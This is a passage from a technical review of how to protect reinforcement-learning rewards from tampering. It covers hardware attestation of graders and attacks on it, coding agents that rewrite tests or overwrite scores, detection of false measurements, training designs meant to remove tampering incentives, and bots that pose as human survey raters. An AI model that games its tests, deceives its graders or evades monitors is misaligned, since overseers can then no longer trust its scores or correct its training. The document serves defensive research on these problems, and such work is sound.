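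Changes in memory are a particular risk when a reward server runs the agent's code in the same virtual machine as the grading program, because the code may be able to rewrite that program. The TEE keeps out software on the rest of the machine, but it doesn't separate programs inside the protected area from each other. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, face a similar problem with AI agents and suggest admitting only prompts that can't execute. A coding agent's work has to execute, so the developer would need to run it in a separate virtual machine and pass only its output to the grader.

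A host can also exploit randomness without falsifying anything. Suppose an AI judge gives a flawed answer full marks one time in ten. If the host has the answer graded 20 times, the probability of getting full marks at least once is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The host can then send only that result, with a valid quote. Deriving the judge's random choices from the verifier's nonce would largely remove this advantage, because repeating the grading would then give the same score.

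### Attesting training, evaluation and guardrails

A quote identifies software, but a regulator or customer may want information about a model, such as which data the developer trained it on. In *PAL*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) put hashes of an operation's inputs and outputs into the quote. For fine-tuning, the inputs and outputs include the original model, the training data, the settings and the resulting model. For evaluation, they include the model, the test data and the score.

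A large dataset may not fit in protected memory, so the training program reads records from an ordinary disk in random order, and the host could change a record after someone has hashed the file. The researchers therefore hash each record as the program reads it. They multiply the hashes and keep the remainder after dividing by a large prime. If three records have hashes 3, 5 and 7 and the prime is 11, the product is 105 and the remainder is 6, whatever the order. They also include each record's position in its hash, so the result changes if the host supplies a different record from the one the program requested.

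They tested this on an Intel processor and one H100, with models of up to 8 billion parameters.

| Operation | Extra time, as a share of the total |
|---|---|
| Training a small model, with data in memory | 0.01% |
| Training the same model, with data on disk | 5.6% |
| Fine-tuning | 0.1–2.3% |
| Evaluation on benchmarks | 0.1–11.2% |
| A chat session of 50 questions | 3.8–11.4% |
| Preparing or analysing a dataset on disk | 38–43% |
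| A single question | 46–66% |

The abstract's figure of less than 11% for common operations is therefore slightly too low. The figures also leave out the overhead of the TEE itself, because the comparison runs used one too. The single question was slow mainly because the system had to hash the whole model first. This took 27 seconds for the largest model, and hashing took only 28 seconds in total for the 50-question session. If an AI judge scored thousands of answers in one session, hashing would therefore add little time to each.

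Chantasantitam and colleagues used a software tool to check that their protocol meets its security goals. The proof assumes that the chips work as designed. The threat model excludes physical attacks and denial of service, and it leaves side channels, such as secrets leaking through a program's timing, to other defences.

Jin and colleagues apply attestation to a guardrail, a program that checks an AI agent's requests or responses and can block unsafe ones. A user receives each response with a signed proof that a named, open-source guardrail ran on it. The TEE made the system 34% slower on average, and each proof took another tenth of a second. Renting a suitable server cost 19 cents an hour, 18.5 times as much as a basic one. The researchers changed the guardrail's code in 10 trials, the proof in 100 and the response in another 100, and every change caused verification to fail.

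A proof can be valid even if the guardrail is poor. Llama Guard 3, one of the guardrails Jin and colleagues tested, caught only 54% of unsafe content, and 41% of the content it flagged was safe. Since the guardrail is public, a dishonest developer can also practise deceiving it. The researchers therefore warn against presenting the proof as evidence of safety. In their experiments, the guardrail model ran on an outside company's servers, so the proof covered the program that called the model but not the model's computation. If a reward server sent answers to a remote AI judge, its proof would likewise not cover the judge's computation.

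### Training on many chips

Attesting one reward server is much easier than attesting the training run that uses its rewards, because the run may involve thousands of graphics chips. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports that only the newest hardware, such as NVIDIA's Blackwell B200, fully supports confidential computing across processors and graphics chips. The H100 and H200 slow training substantially because they pass data through encrypted buffers, and the older A100 has no trusted execution environment (TEE).

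Ge and colleagues instead run most of the computation on ordinary graphics chips and use a processor's TEE to check it. Their example is differentially private training, which limits each person's influence on a model and adds random noise to hide what remains. The noise makes the model less accurate, so a company might secretly leave it out. The TEE adds the noise itself and recalculates randomly chosen steps of the chips' work. This took 4.4% to 14.9% longer than unverified private training, whereas training language models entirely inside the processor's TEE took eight to nine times as long.

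Each additional random check raises the chance of catching a cheat, as with PyCRA's repeated challenges. If the TEE checks a random one in 20 steps and always recognises cheating in the steps it checks, it has a 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%, chance of catching a company that cheats on 50 steps. Graphics chips and processors give slightly different answers even when nobody cheats, so the checker has to tolerate small differences, and a company can cheat by amounts within that tolerance. Ge and colleagues limit how much discrepancy can build up across the checked steps.

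They set the threshold at 50 steps because cheating on fewer gained the company little or nothing in the attacks they tried. That threshold might not be safe for rewards, where cheating successfully once may be enough.

For larger runs, Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest that each machine could attest its own share of the data, and a verifier could combine the hashes. They leave proofs of distributed training to future work, partly because some machines might be corrupt. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 ways hardware could help enforce rules on AI and puts cryptographic proof of training among the least mature. A verifier can now collect quotes from many individual machines, but these don't prove that the machines together carried out the declared training run.

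### TEE.fail and physical attacks

All these systems depend on the chip's signing keys staying secret. In 2025 Chuang, Seto and colleagues showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract them cheaply (*TEE.fail*, 2026). They placed a device between the processor and its memory to observe the encrypted traffic, using equipment that cost less than $1,000, compared with about $170,000 in earlier work. They obtained attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines that the official checks rated as trustworthy.

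With such a key, they could sign a quote describing any software. The owner of one genuine server could do the same, then run an edited grading program on an ordinary computer and present quotes listing only approved software. The researchers also passed off another computer's NVIDIA attestation as their own, and ran work on graphics chips without TEE protection while passing the checks. On AMD's newest server processors, they extracted signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine.

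SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* reports that two attacks disclosed earlier that year, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on older DDR4 memory. TEE.fail works on current DDR5 memory. A software update won't fix it, because the weakness is in how the processor encrypts memory. Identical data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text, and Chuang and colleagues report that Intel says it can't change this on existing chips.

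Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) replies that physical attacks of this kind are out of scope, meaning that the company never intended its products to resist them. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) takes the same position and says the company plans no mitigations. Asad and colleagues think this exclusion is supported by the attacks, which confirm that a TEE's security depends on whoever has physical custody of the machine. Chuang and colleagues object that many services use TEEs so that customers don't have to trust the operator.

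The exclusion is reasonable for someone who rents a server from a cloud company with no interest in the result, but it is a serious problem for a treaty on AI training, where the host owns the building and may want to cheat. Ansari argues that hardware for enforcing rules on AI training should aim for tamper evidence, as the IAEA does, rather than tamper-proofing. Seals on server cabinets would be one way to provide that evidence. A later section considers whether the exclusion matters when the adversary is the model being trained.

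An attacker does not always need physical access. Asad and colleagues mention that researchers combined firmware flaws in AMD's first processors of this type to extract the secret behind the signing key, which let them forge reports.

### Tying a quote to an owner or a site

An ordinary quote shows what software a machine loaded but not where the machine is. This allows a relay attack, in which a machine forwards its challenge to a second machine and returns that machine's quote. A fresh nonce doesn't prevent this, because the second machine signs it. If the quote contains a hash of the reward, the second machine must at least have calculated that reward with approved software. But that machine could still be in a place where someone has tampered with its hardware.

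Rezabek and colleagues propose linking the TEE's quote to a TPM in the same server, with a certificate from the cloud company that owns it. The verifier checks that the two sets of measurements match. They assume that a cloud company would lose more from a damaged reputation than it could gain by attacking its own servers.

*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes a simpler method that doesn't need a TPM. Every processor of this kind has a unique identifier, and the organization that manages the machine signs a certificate containing it. The verifier checks that this identifier matches the one in the quote or in the chip maker's certificates. An attacker who has extracted a key from their own server will fail this check, because the chip maker's certificate ties that key to the attacker's processor. The organization can also revoke its certificate without waiting for the chip maker.

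On Intel processors, the extra check took about 5 milliseconds. Sakurai contrasts this with the 300 to 550 milliseconds a TPM needs to produce a quote. The difference would hardly matter for a reward that takes minutes of testing to calculate, so a better argument for the method is that it works with several makers' chips.

Intel is working on a similar scheme. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) defines a signed statement that a particular Intel machine belongs to a named owner. According to Sakurai, AMD already offers cloud companies keys that identify them in attestation reports. The Proof of Cloud Alliance goes further and keeps a public register of where processors are. Its measures include in-person visits by members and tamper-evident radio tags on machines. Adding a machine requires a majority vote.

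A certificate from the owner helps only if the verifier trusts the owner. Sakurai's method explicitly does not cover attackers who can physically reach the organization's machines, and a host state could reach its own. The alliance's visits are closer to a safeguards inspection, but a visit shows only where the machine was that day. Someone could move or open the machine later, so the verifier would still need seals or cameras to maintain continuity of knowledge.

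### What attestation establishes about a reward

A training program can require a valid quote before it accepts a reward r for a test log x. The quote must contain the training program's nonce, the approved hashes, and a hash of x and r. If nobody has stolen the signing keys, physically attacked the machine, or changed the grading program in memory, an accepted r is the number that the approved grading program gave for exactly that log after the training program issued the nonce.

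In Everitt and colleagues' terms, attestation can detect reward-function tampering that changes a measured file before the file loads. It doesn't rule out reward-input tampering, because the log may be false, and it doesn't show that the approved program rewards what the developer wanted.

A developer can extend the guarantee by attesting the machine that runs the tests and requiring it to sign the log. The grading server's quote would then show that the server had received the log that the test machine signed. But the log would still come from a machine that has to run the agent's code.

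## Protecting reward inputs during training

Attesting the grader doesn't show that the test log is true, so the developer must also protect everything that feeds the grader during every episode, meaning every complete attempt at a task. Most of the checks must run automatically because a large training run can have tens of thousands of episodes between weight updates.

### A procedure for a coding agent

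Each step below resembles a method that inspectors use on physical equipment.

1. List every file, process and network service that can change the score. Besides the tests and the grading program, the list should cover the testing tool, its settings, stored copies of software packages and the system clock. A state gives inspectors a similar description of each plant's design.
2. Put the tests and the grading program where the agent can't write to them, preferably on another machine. This is the equivalent of a store that the host's officials can't enter.
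3. Hash the protected files before and after each episode, from a process the agent can't reach, and compare the results with a list kept elsewhere. This resembles checking a seal. It misses an agent that edits a file, runs the tests and restores the original, just as an inspector may miss a seal that someone slipped off and put back.
4. Send every command, file change and test result to an append-only log, which accepts new entries but offers no way to alter old ones. Numbering the entries exposes gaps, as message numbers do in data from a seismic station.
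5. Grade from a clean copy. Take only the agent's changes to the source code, apply them to a fresh copy of the repository with the original tests, and run it with no network connection. An arms inspector similarly prefers an instrument that the host has not been alone with.
6. Have people examine a random sample of episodes, including some with unremarkable scores, as inspectors do with containers.
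7. Decide in advance what happens to a suspect episode, and how far to roll back training if earlier ones turn out to be false. Safeguards engineers write the same kind of plan for re-establishing that data are authentic.

Step 5 makes most edits to the test files harmless because the developer discards the edited files. But the agent's code still runs alongside the tests in the clean copy. It is safer to send the code only the test inputs and compare its outputs on another machine that holds the expected answers.

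Checking episodes by hand finds common tampering quickly but can easily miss rare tampering. Suppose an update uses 25,000 episodes, 500 of which involved tampering. By the formula for sampling containers, reviewers who recognise every case need to read about 115 episodes for a 90% chance of finding at least one. If only 25 involved tampering, they need to read about 2,200. Finding one case still leaves the rewards from the others in the batch.

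The choice in step 7 depends on how the training algorithm uses rewards. A common method compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts pass, one of them by tampering. The average is 0.25, so the tampered attempt gets an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and the model becomes more likely to repeat it. Discarding that attempt prevents it from affecting the model. Scoring it as zero lowers the average to about 0.19 and gives the attempt an advantage of about −0.19, so training discourages it. Scoring it as zero is better when the evidence is clear, but it also discourages any honest solution that is wrongly flagged.

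### How Xiaomi attacked its own environments

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on two language models from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, describes how the company looked for weaknesses before and during training. Each update used 1,568 tasks with 16 attempts at each, or about 25,000 episodes. Roughly two-thirds of the tasks involved coding.

Leaked solutions were the recurring problem in software repair. In one case, the model was asked to fix a fault in pytest, a testing tool, and it installed a newer release and read the code to see how the maintainers had fixed the fault. In Everitt and colleagues' terms this is closer to gaming than to tampering, but a pass no longer showed that the model could work out the repair from the description.

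Xiaomi therefore removed build logs, leftover patches and cached files that might contain the answer, deleted later versions from each project's history, and cut off network access. It then ran a "hack agent" in the prepared environments to try known exploits and search for new ones. The agent found many that had not appeared in earlier training and that the cleaning had missed. Engineers fixed these and ran the agent again, which repeatedly exposed more. They stopped when it could find no successful exploit in any environment.

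Xiaomi used its search to decide when the environments were ready. The Los Alamos team that attacked seals instead wanted to show users which attacks to look for, and it defeated every seal it studied. A software developer has an advantage because it can repair an environment and test it again, whereas seal users almost never adopted the countermeasures the Los Alamos team suggested.

A search that finds no exploit is weak evidence that none exists, because training is a much larger search. Suppose every environment contains an exploit that a random attempt finds one time in 1,000. A hack agent would probably miss it in 100 attempts, just as a fuzz test of a radiation detector would probably miss an equally rare trigger. But over 25,000 training episodes, the model would find it about 25 times, and each success would make the next more likely. To be 95% confident that fewer than one attempt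 in 25,000 would succeed, a developer would need about 75,000 attempts with no successes. This calculation also assumes that the hack agent searches in the same way as the model in training. Xiaomi guided its agent with examples from early experiments, which may have drawn it towards familiar weaknesses.

Xiaomi audited episodes throughout training because a model may discover new shortcuts as it changes. When an AI grader confirmed that a solution depended on a leaked answer, the system set the reward to zero before recalculating the group's average. The share of confirmed hacks stayed below 2%, but that could still mean up to about 500 per update, and it excludes any the grader missed. The company also trained the models on corrected examples of their earlier hacking, so the figure doesn't show how much the hack agent contributed.

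The company also checked the tests. If a task came with a known correct repair, the tests for the fault had to fail before the repair and pass after it, with the same result in eight reruns. A coding agent then attempted each task four times, and an auditing agent compared its judgment of each solution with the test result. If the auditing agent thought a passing solution was wrong, the tests might be incomplete, and if it thought a failing solution was right, they might be too strict.

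### Agents that edit their own scaffolding

Keeping the grader out of the agent's reach is harder when the agent's job is to improve its own harness, the code that calls the language model, runs its tools and records its results. Such an agent proposes a change to the harness, tests the new version and keeps it if the score rises. Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, give the example of a large and mostly useful change in which two lines overwrite the measured accuracy with 1.0 before the result is saved.

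Each case is classified by where in the cycle it occurs and what has gone wrong. A case can occur in execution (running a version), evaluation, selection (choosing which version to keep), recording, or propagation (carrying material into later rounds). The fault can be an invalid measurement, a record that doesn't match the event, a breach of procedure, unauthorised access, an altered protected file, a false source, or a missing item such as a deleted test.

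The researchers used OpenAI's language model GPT-5.6 Luna to audit the published records of four self-improving systems. They also included ScientistOne, a research system that edits its workspace but does not evolve its own harness.

| System | Rounds with at least one finding | Findings per round | Findings carried by the final best agent | Where findings were concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
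| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | Records too incomplete to tell | Execution |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 5.2 | Evaluation |
| DGM | 63.1% | 1.18 | 3.5 | Recording |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 1.0 | Execution |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 0.3 | Evaluation |

In HyperAgents and DGM, some findings from the first ten rounds remained in the final agent after 80 to 100 rounds. A false score in an early round can do lasting damage because later versions inherit the code that produced it.

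These rates reflect what one auditor flagged, not confirmed cases. When the researchers planted known examples in real changes, Luna found 74.9% of the tampering and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless edits. If each clean round contained three harmless edits that looked as suspicious as the planted ones, Luna would flag something in about 18% of those rounds, which is AFlow's entire rate. False alarms alone would account for HyperAgents' rate if there were about 20 such edits per round. Wang and colleagues also define tampering regardless of intent or whether it raised the score, so careless bookkeeping can count.

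The pattern suggests protecting evaluation, selection and recording, which a developer can keep in code that the agent can't edit. Of HyperAgents' findings, 59% were in evaluation alone. But an agent that improves its own harness must be able to change how it executes tasks, and 42% of ADAS's findings were in task execution.

### Detecting false measurements without knowing the truth

A developer may also try to detect tampering from the episode itself. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) divides the data into a trusted set, where people understand the actions well enough to know that the measurements are correct, and an untrusted set, where some measurements are false and nobody knows which. A developer is in roughly this position when a model first imitates human work and then, after reinforcement learning, does things people can't follow.

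One of their four datasets consists of short Python programs about a diamond in a vault. A "robber" and a "protector" each take several actions, and three measurements report whether the vault contains something as shiny as a diamond, something as hard as one, and something labelled "Diamond". Without tampering, the robber takes nothing important and all three measurements are correct. With tampering, the robber removes the diamond, a hard rock takes its place, and altered code reports the expected shine and label.

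The training data contain 5,000 trusted programs and 20,000 untrusted ones. Of the untrusted programs, 8,000 have a diamond and three positive measurements, and 2,000 have three positive measurements but no diamond. The detector has to tell these two groups apart without seeing a labelled example of tampering. Two rules fit the trusted data equally well, "the diamond is there" and "all the measurements are positive", so a model trained on that data may learn the wrong one.

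Roger and colleagues score a detector by the probability that it ranks a random real case above a random false one. Suppose it gives three real cases scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two false ones 0.8 and 0.2. The real case ranks higher in four of the six possible pairs, so the result is 0.67. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. Their methods beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but fell short of the maximum. On the diamond programs, a model trained with the true labels found the task easy, so the main obstacle there was the missing labels rather than the model's ability. The researchers wrote the tampering into the data by hand, so the results don't show whether a detector would recognise methods that a model discovered for itself.

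Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, studied tampering that arose during training. They gave two small language models programming problems and permission to edit the test function, but did not suggest that they edit it. In about the first ten updates, the models often rewrote the tests but included checks that their own solutions failed. The models then went back to solving the problems. After about 25 updates, they started rewriting the tests again, this time replacing the checks with statements that always passed.

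To detect this, Wu and Tang looked at the models' internal activity, which is a long list of numbers. They took 60 pairs of sentences unrelated to programming that differed only in whether they described taking an illegitimate shortcut, and averaged the differences in activity across the pairs to get a direction. Measuring how far an episode's activity lay along that direction separated tampering from other episodes far better than guessing, with a score of 0.97, against 0.51 to 0.57 for directions such as wordiness. The method needed no labelled examples of tampering. But the comparison included failed honest attempts as well as successful ones, whereas the 2023 test compares only cases in which every measurement looks good. Rewriting a test function is also easy to catch by other means, and Wu and Tang note that restricting write access is generally simpler. They also use the measurement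 as a penalty during training, and a later section covers what happens when a model trains against a detector.

The experiments also suggest that developers can take the simple precaution of avoiding tasks the model can hardly ever solve, since such tasks make tampering relatively more rewarding. When the problems were easier, one of the two models kept solving them and never returned to tampering, though the other did. Limiting how many correct solutions could contribute to each update made both models tamper sooner.

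### Rewarding the agent by its current standard

All these measures try to block or detect tampering. Everitt and colleagues doubt that isolating or encrypting the reward process will keep working as agents become more capable. They look instead for designs in which an agent gains nothing by tampering.

In a causal influence diagram, an arrow runs from each thing to whatever it directly affects. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if that thing lies on a chain of arrows from one of the agent's actions to its reward. In ordinary reinforcement learning, one such chain runs from the action to the reward function and then to the reward. A diagram can rule out an incentive by showing that no such chain exists, but a chain doesn't prove that the agent will exploit it.

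Their main remedy for reward-function tampering changes which reward function the agent uses when it plans. An ordinary agent at time k tries to maximise

Σ R(Sₜ; Θᴿₜ),

where each future state is scored by whatever reward function is in place at that future time t. Under current-reward-function optimization it maximises

Σ R(Sₜ; Θᴿₖ),

so the function in place now scores every future state. A coding agent of this kind gains nothing by planning to edit its grader to give full marks, because the present grader would still give the unfinished software a low score.

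Such an agent may still resist correction. In one version of the toy world, the reward function wrongly favours rocks until the agent passes a user, who changes it to favour diamonds. An agent that foresees how the change would redirect its later actions avoids the user and collects rocks. An agent that plans as though its present reward function would guide all its later actions has no reason to avoid the user and ends up collecting diamonds, as intended.

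Both designs assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions, and that it scores the state of the world, not the reward function itself. The first assumption fails if others can read the function, because the agent might change the function to convince them that the agent will cooperate. If the agent plans for changes to its reward function, the function must also carry no useful information about the world. Otherwise, the agent may alter it to learn from the user's reaction.

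None of this prevents reward-input tampering. To prevent it, Everitt and colleagues suggest scoring the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its camera image. An agent that has taped pictures of diamonds over its lens can still predict that there are no diamonds in the goal area. But the designer has to interpret those beliefs correctly, or the agent may find beliefs that the reward function scores incorrectly.

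### Checking an experience before learning from it

These designs concern agents that plan with an explicit reward function, but many training algorithms reinforce whatever scored well. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) applies the idea when the agent learns. When a reward differs from what the agent's model of the reward predicts, the method trains two copies of the agent, one with the new experience and one without it. It then scores how each copy would behave, using the original agent's current estimate of value, and keeps the experience only if learning from it does not lower the score.

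Suppose that estimate is always within 5 points of the true value. An experience that the method accepts can then leave the trained copy at most 10 points worse than the other, because the estimate could be 5 points too high for the trained copy and 5 points too low for the other. The guarantee doesn't provide a way to get an estimate that accurate. The method starts from untampered data, and without such data it did no better than an ordinary learner.

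The experiments covered four small grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks, with ten runs of each. In one robot task, an arm could press a hidden button for a one-off bonus of 50. Ordinary learners exploited the false rewards, while the new method did about as well as agents trained on the true reward. However, freezing the reward model after the initial training worked equally well in five of the seven tasks, so most of the evidence for the check itself comes from the other two.

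The grid world closest to reward-input tampering has a bucket that makes every tomato plant look watered. The method worked there only when its predictions used a model that tracked the real state of the plants. A developer whose inputs may be false usually lacks that information. The method also can't reject an exploit that already scores well under its estimate, such as circling to collect point-scoring boosts in a racing game instead of finishing the course.

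With these checks, training on the robot tasks took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long. The slowdown would probably be much greater for a large language model, since every check involves training two copies. Discarding a suspect experience worked better here than keeping it with a penalty, because the penalised data distorted later forecasts. Xiaomi made the opposite choice, but its system uses rewards differently.

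### Asking about an action the agent did not take

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) separates the action an agent takes from the action it gets feedback on. At each step the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one, asks a supervisor how good the other would be, and learns only from that answer.

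Suppose the agent can work, which the supervisor rates 1, or tamper, which the supervisor rates 0 but which adds 10 to whatever feedback arrives. In ordinary training, working earns 1 and tampering earns 10, so the agent learns to tamper. With separate draws, suppose it tampers half the time. The feedback is then inflated by 5 on average, whichever action the agent asks about:

average answer about working = 1 + 5 = 6

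average answer about tampering = 0 + 5 = 5.

The reward for working stays 1 higher than the reward for tampering however often the agent tampers, so on average each update moves the agent towards working. This holds even if the supervisor doesn't notice the tampering.

The proof holds only if tampering adds the same amount to every answer. If tampering replaced every answer with a 10, the agent would learn nothing from the steps on which it tampered. If tampering added 10 only to answers about tampering, the averages would be 1 for working and 5 for tampering, and the agent would again have an incentive to tamper. The supervisor must also judge an action's long-term consequences correctly, because the agent optimises only the immediate approval.

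In a simulated three-dimensional world, agents trained with decoupled approval performed the task well without tampering, while ordinary agents tampered. The experiments used an artificial approval signal that was designed to be accurate. *REALab* (2020), the paper on the simulator, reports that the experimenters had to adjust how easy tampering was, because agents never discovered it when the feedback devices were too far away.

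Decoupled approval does not fit a coding agent's test results because the developer would have to run the repair that the agent asked about, which would give that code a chance to interfere with its own score. The approval would instead have to come from a person or a model that reads the proposed repair without running it. If the agent's other actions could persuade that judge to rate tampering more favorably, they would no longer add the same amount to every answer, and decoupled approval's guarantee would fail.

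## Checking that human feedback is human and reflects the person's judgment

A developer who relies on people's approval needs to know that it comes from people. This matters most in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chatbots. Raters judge a model's answers, often by choosing the better of two, and the developer trains a second program, the reward model, to predict their choices. Those predictions then serve as the reward. Raters are therefore sensors in the reward channel. They usually work at home for a small fee and can save effort by asking a chatbot which answer is better. The platform can sign each judgment it receives, but the signature won't show whether the rater or a chatbot made it.

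The developer must establish four separate things: that a person is present, that each person takes part only once, that the answers are their own, and that they understood what they judged. For example, a worker with a genuine passport may paste in a chatbot's answers, and another may answer every question unaided but get most of them wrong.

| What the developer wants to know | Check | What can get past it | Privacy cost |
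|---|---|---|---|
| Is a person present? | Supervised site | A bribed supervisor | Staff watch people work and know where they were |
| Is it one person, once? | Government ID and a selfie | A borrowed, bought or stolen account | The platform holds identity documents and a picture of the face |
| Is it one person, once? | Personhood credential | A borrowed or bought credential | The issuer learns who applied, but platforms need not |
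| Is the answer their own? | Typing and paste records | A second device, or retyping | The log can include text the worker deleted |
| Did they understand? | Repeated items | A consistent mistake | The developer builds a record of each rater's consistency |
| Did they understand? | Expert re-rating | A mistake the expert shares | Another person reads the rater's opinions |

### An automated respondent that passes the checks

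Survey companies have long used attention checks, questions that anyone who reads them can answer, such as an instruction to select "disagree". In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built a program that passed 99.8% of 6,000 such checks. The program gives each question to OpenAI's model o4-mini, along with an invented person's age, income, education and previous answers. It also imitates reading pauses, mouse movements and typing errors. One question told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi, and the program typed 17 every time.

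This result measures the chance that an agent passes once somebody sends it. The share of real responses that come from agents also depends on how many people deploy them and get them past a platform's account checks. The Los Alamos team likewise showed that people could open seals, but not how often thieves did. Westwood acknowledges that nobody has a precise measure of the problem's extent.

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues object in *Reply to Westwood* (2026) that completing one survey is much easier than staying on a managed platform, where an agent needs a credible account history and must avoid detection across many surveys. They also complain that Westwood withheld his code. The journal that published Westwood's study rejected the reply, which contains no new measurements.

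The measurements come from a separate preprint, *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, led by Andrew Gordon, who also co-wrote the reply. The researchers recruited 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. Their detector flagged 11–16% of responses on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and at most 1% on every other platform. The flagged responses looked more like the work of scripted bots than of language models.

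Gordon works for Prolific, a platform that supplies survey participants, and Rothschild used to advise it. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Prolific also funded the prevalence study and built the detector it used. Westwood objects that nobody outside the company can test the detector because Prolific hasn't released it. Prolific benefits from a low figure, so the result would be much more persuasive if outside researchers could test the detector.

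In a trial, the detector caught all 125 surveys that AI agents had completed and cleared all 124 that people had. Even so, 124 cases are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 2.4%, so the detections outside Mechanical Turk may all be mistakes. But a custom agent like Westwood's might be harder to catch than those in the trial, which were four commercial chatbots and an agent that Prolific had built. If the detector caught only one custom agent in 20, a measured rate of 1% could mean that agents had written 20% of the responses, though nobody has shown that this is happening.

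Another preprint, *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, reports much higher figures. Failure rates on its tests for AI ranged from 6% to 41% across seven platforms, compared with 2.4% among people who took the tests in person. Some of those who failed online may have been people who consulted a chatbot or paid little attention, so the difference probably overstates the share of agents. Both preprints find large differences between platforms, which makes the choice of platform an important safeguard.

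### Limiting each person to one account

Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* shows how much the share of respondents who pass depends on the check. Of 11,114 people who took a survey in November 2024, 82% passed its trap questions, 52% passed an automated screening system, and 36% matched a voter file. A voter file match is good evidence that a named person exists, but requiring one excludes real people who aren't registered to vote.

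CloudResearch, another survey platform, requires government identification and a matching selfie. It concedes that an agent could use a stolen identity or a compromised account, but argues that this is hard to do on a large scale. Workers must also trust the company with their documents.

A personhood credential could reveal less. In one possible design, an issuer checks that an applicant is a real person who doesn't already have a credential, then signs a secret number on the applicant's phone without seeing it. When the person joins a platform, the phone gives a zero-knowledge proof that it holds a signed number. It also hashes the number with the platform's name to make a pseudonym. The same person always gets the same pseudonym on that platform, so they can't open a second account. Two platforms can't tell that their pseudonyms belong to one person.

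The credential doesn't show who is at the keyboard, because its holder can lend it to someone else or let an agent use it. But it does make fraud harder to scale, because a person who wants ten accounts must find nine other people willing to give up their credentials.

### Discouraging and detecting AI use

A person who passes every identity check can still hand the work to a chatbot. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, tested ways to detect and discourage this in a survey about drones. They flagged participants who admitted to using AI, pasted something for every open question, or both copied text from the survey and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere. These signs suggest AI use but don't prove it.

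Researchers flagged 8% of 50 participants on Prolific and 83.7% of 49 on Mechanical Turk for suspected AI use. When they asked another 50 people on Prolific to agree not to use AI, they flagged none. The two Prolific groups differ by only four people, so the difference could easily be chance. Other results suggest that a request is not enough. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) cites an experiment in which up to 24% of workers used AI after being asked not to. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* reports that about 9% of 928 participants on Prolific submitted answers they could not have typed themselves, despite measures to deter them.

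Xu and Malkin blocked copy and paste on Mechanical Turk, with mixed results. They estimate that at least 27.5% of participants still used AI. Another 13.7% left no typing record, possibly because they had disabled the software that collected it. Preventing AI use also doesn't make someone put in effort, and many answers were useless, such as "yes" in reply to an open question.

In February 2026 the same researchers tested three commercial agents that can operate a web browser. Google's Gemini refused to complete any survey. When the survey asked for human answers, Anthropic's Claude refused all 30 times, but Perplexity's agent completed 7 of 30. When Claude and Perplexity's agent finished a survey, they nearly always reported that they were AI. A request for human answers is therefore a simple way to stop some commercial agents, though it wouldn't stop one whose owner had instructed it to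 pose as a person, as Westwood's program did.

Speed and quality are poor guides to whether a participant used AI. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026), 28 of the 44 surveyed researchers who had noticed AI use by crowd workers mentioned unusually fast completion as a sign. But the participants Xu and Malkin suspected of using AI took longer than the others, with a median of about ten minutes against six, although this difference could be due to chance. They also did worse on a comprehension question, while suspected users in the keystroke study outperformed other participants.

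A developer who keeps only the workers who agree best with experts may favour those who secretly use AI. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), language models agreed with human coders more closely than crowd workers did.

Preference labels are harder to check than written answers because a rater may only click A or B. A rater who uses a chatbot to choose still has to give it the text, so *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), a study in which people labelled posts about well-being, flagged participants who selected and copied text. This check would miss someone who photographed the screen with a phone. Recording the whole screen would also miss the phone, and could expose private messages.

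Even a paste record can be intrusive. Xu and Malkin's log showed that one participant pasted the words "Ask ChatGPT" and deleted them before submitting the answer. This was useful evidence, but the participant had chosen not to send it. WU Vienna's *Detect and Prevent AI in Online Surveys Guide* recommends recording only whether someone typed or pasted, which protects workers better but would have missed this clue.

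### How AI labels can reverse a ranking

Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B 45% of the time, while an AI labeller prefers A 80% of the time. If 20% of the labels secretly come from the AI, the measured preference for A is

0.8 × 45% + 0.2 × 80% = 36% + 16% = 52%.

The developer would conclude that people prefer A and would train the model to produce answers like it. The ranking flips once the AI supplies more than one label in seven, because 45 + 35/7 = 50.

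Collecting more labels makes this worse. With 100 labels, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so 52% looks like a tie. With 10,000 labels, it is 0.5 points, so the same 52% makes the false preference look certain.

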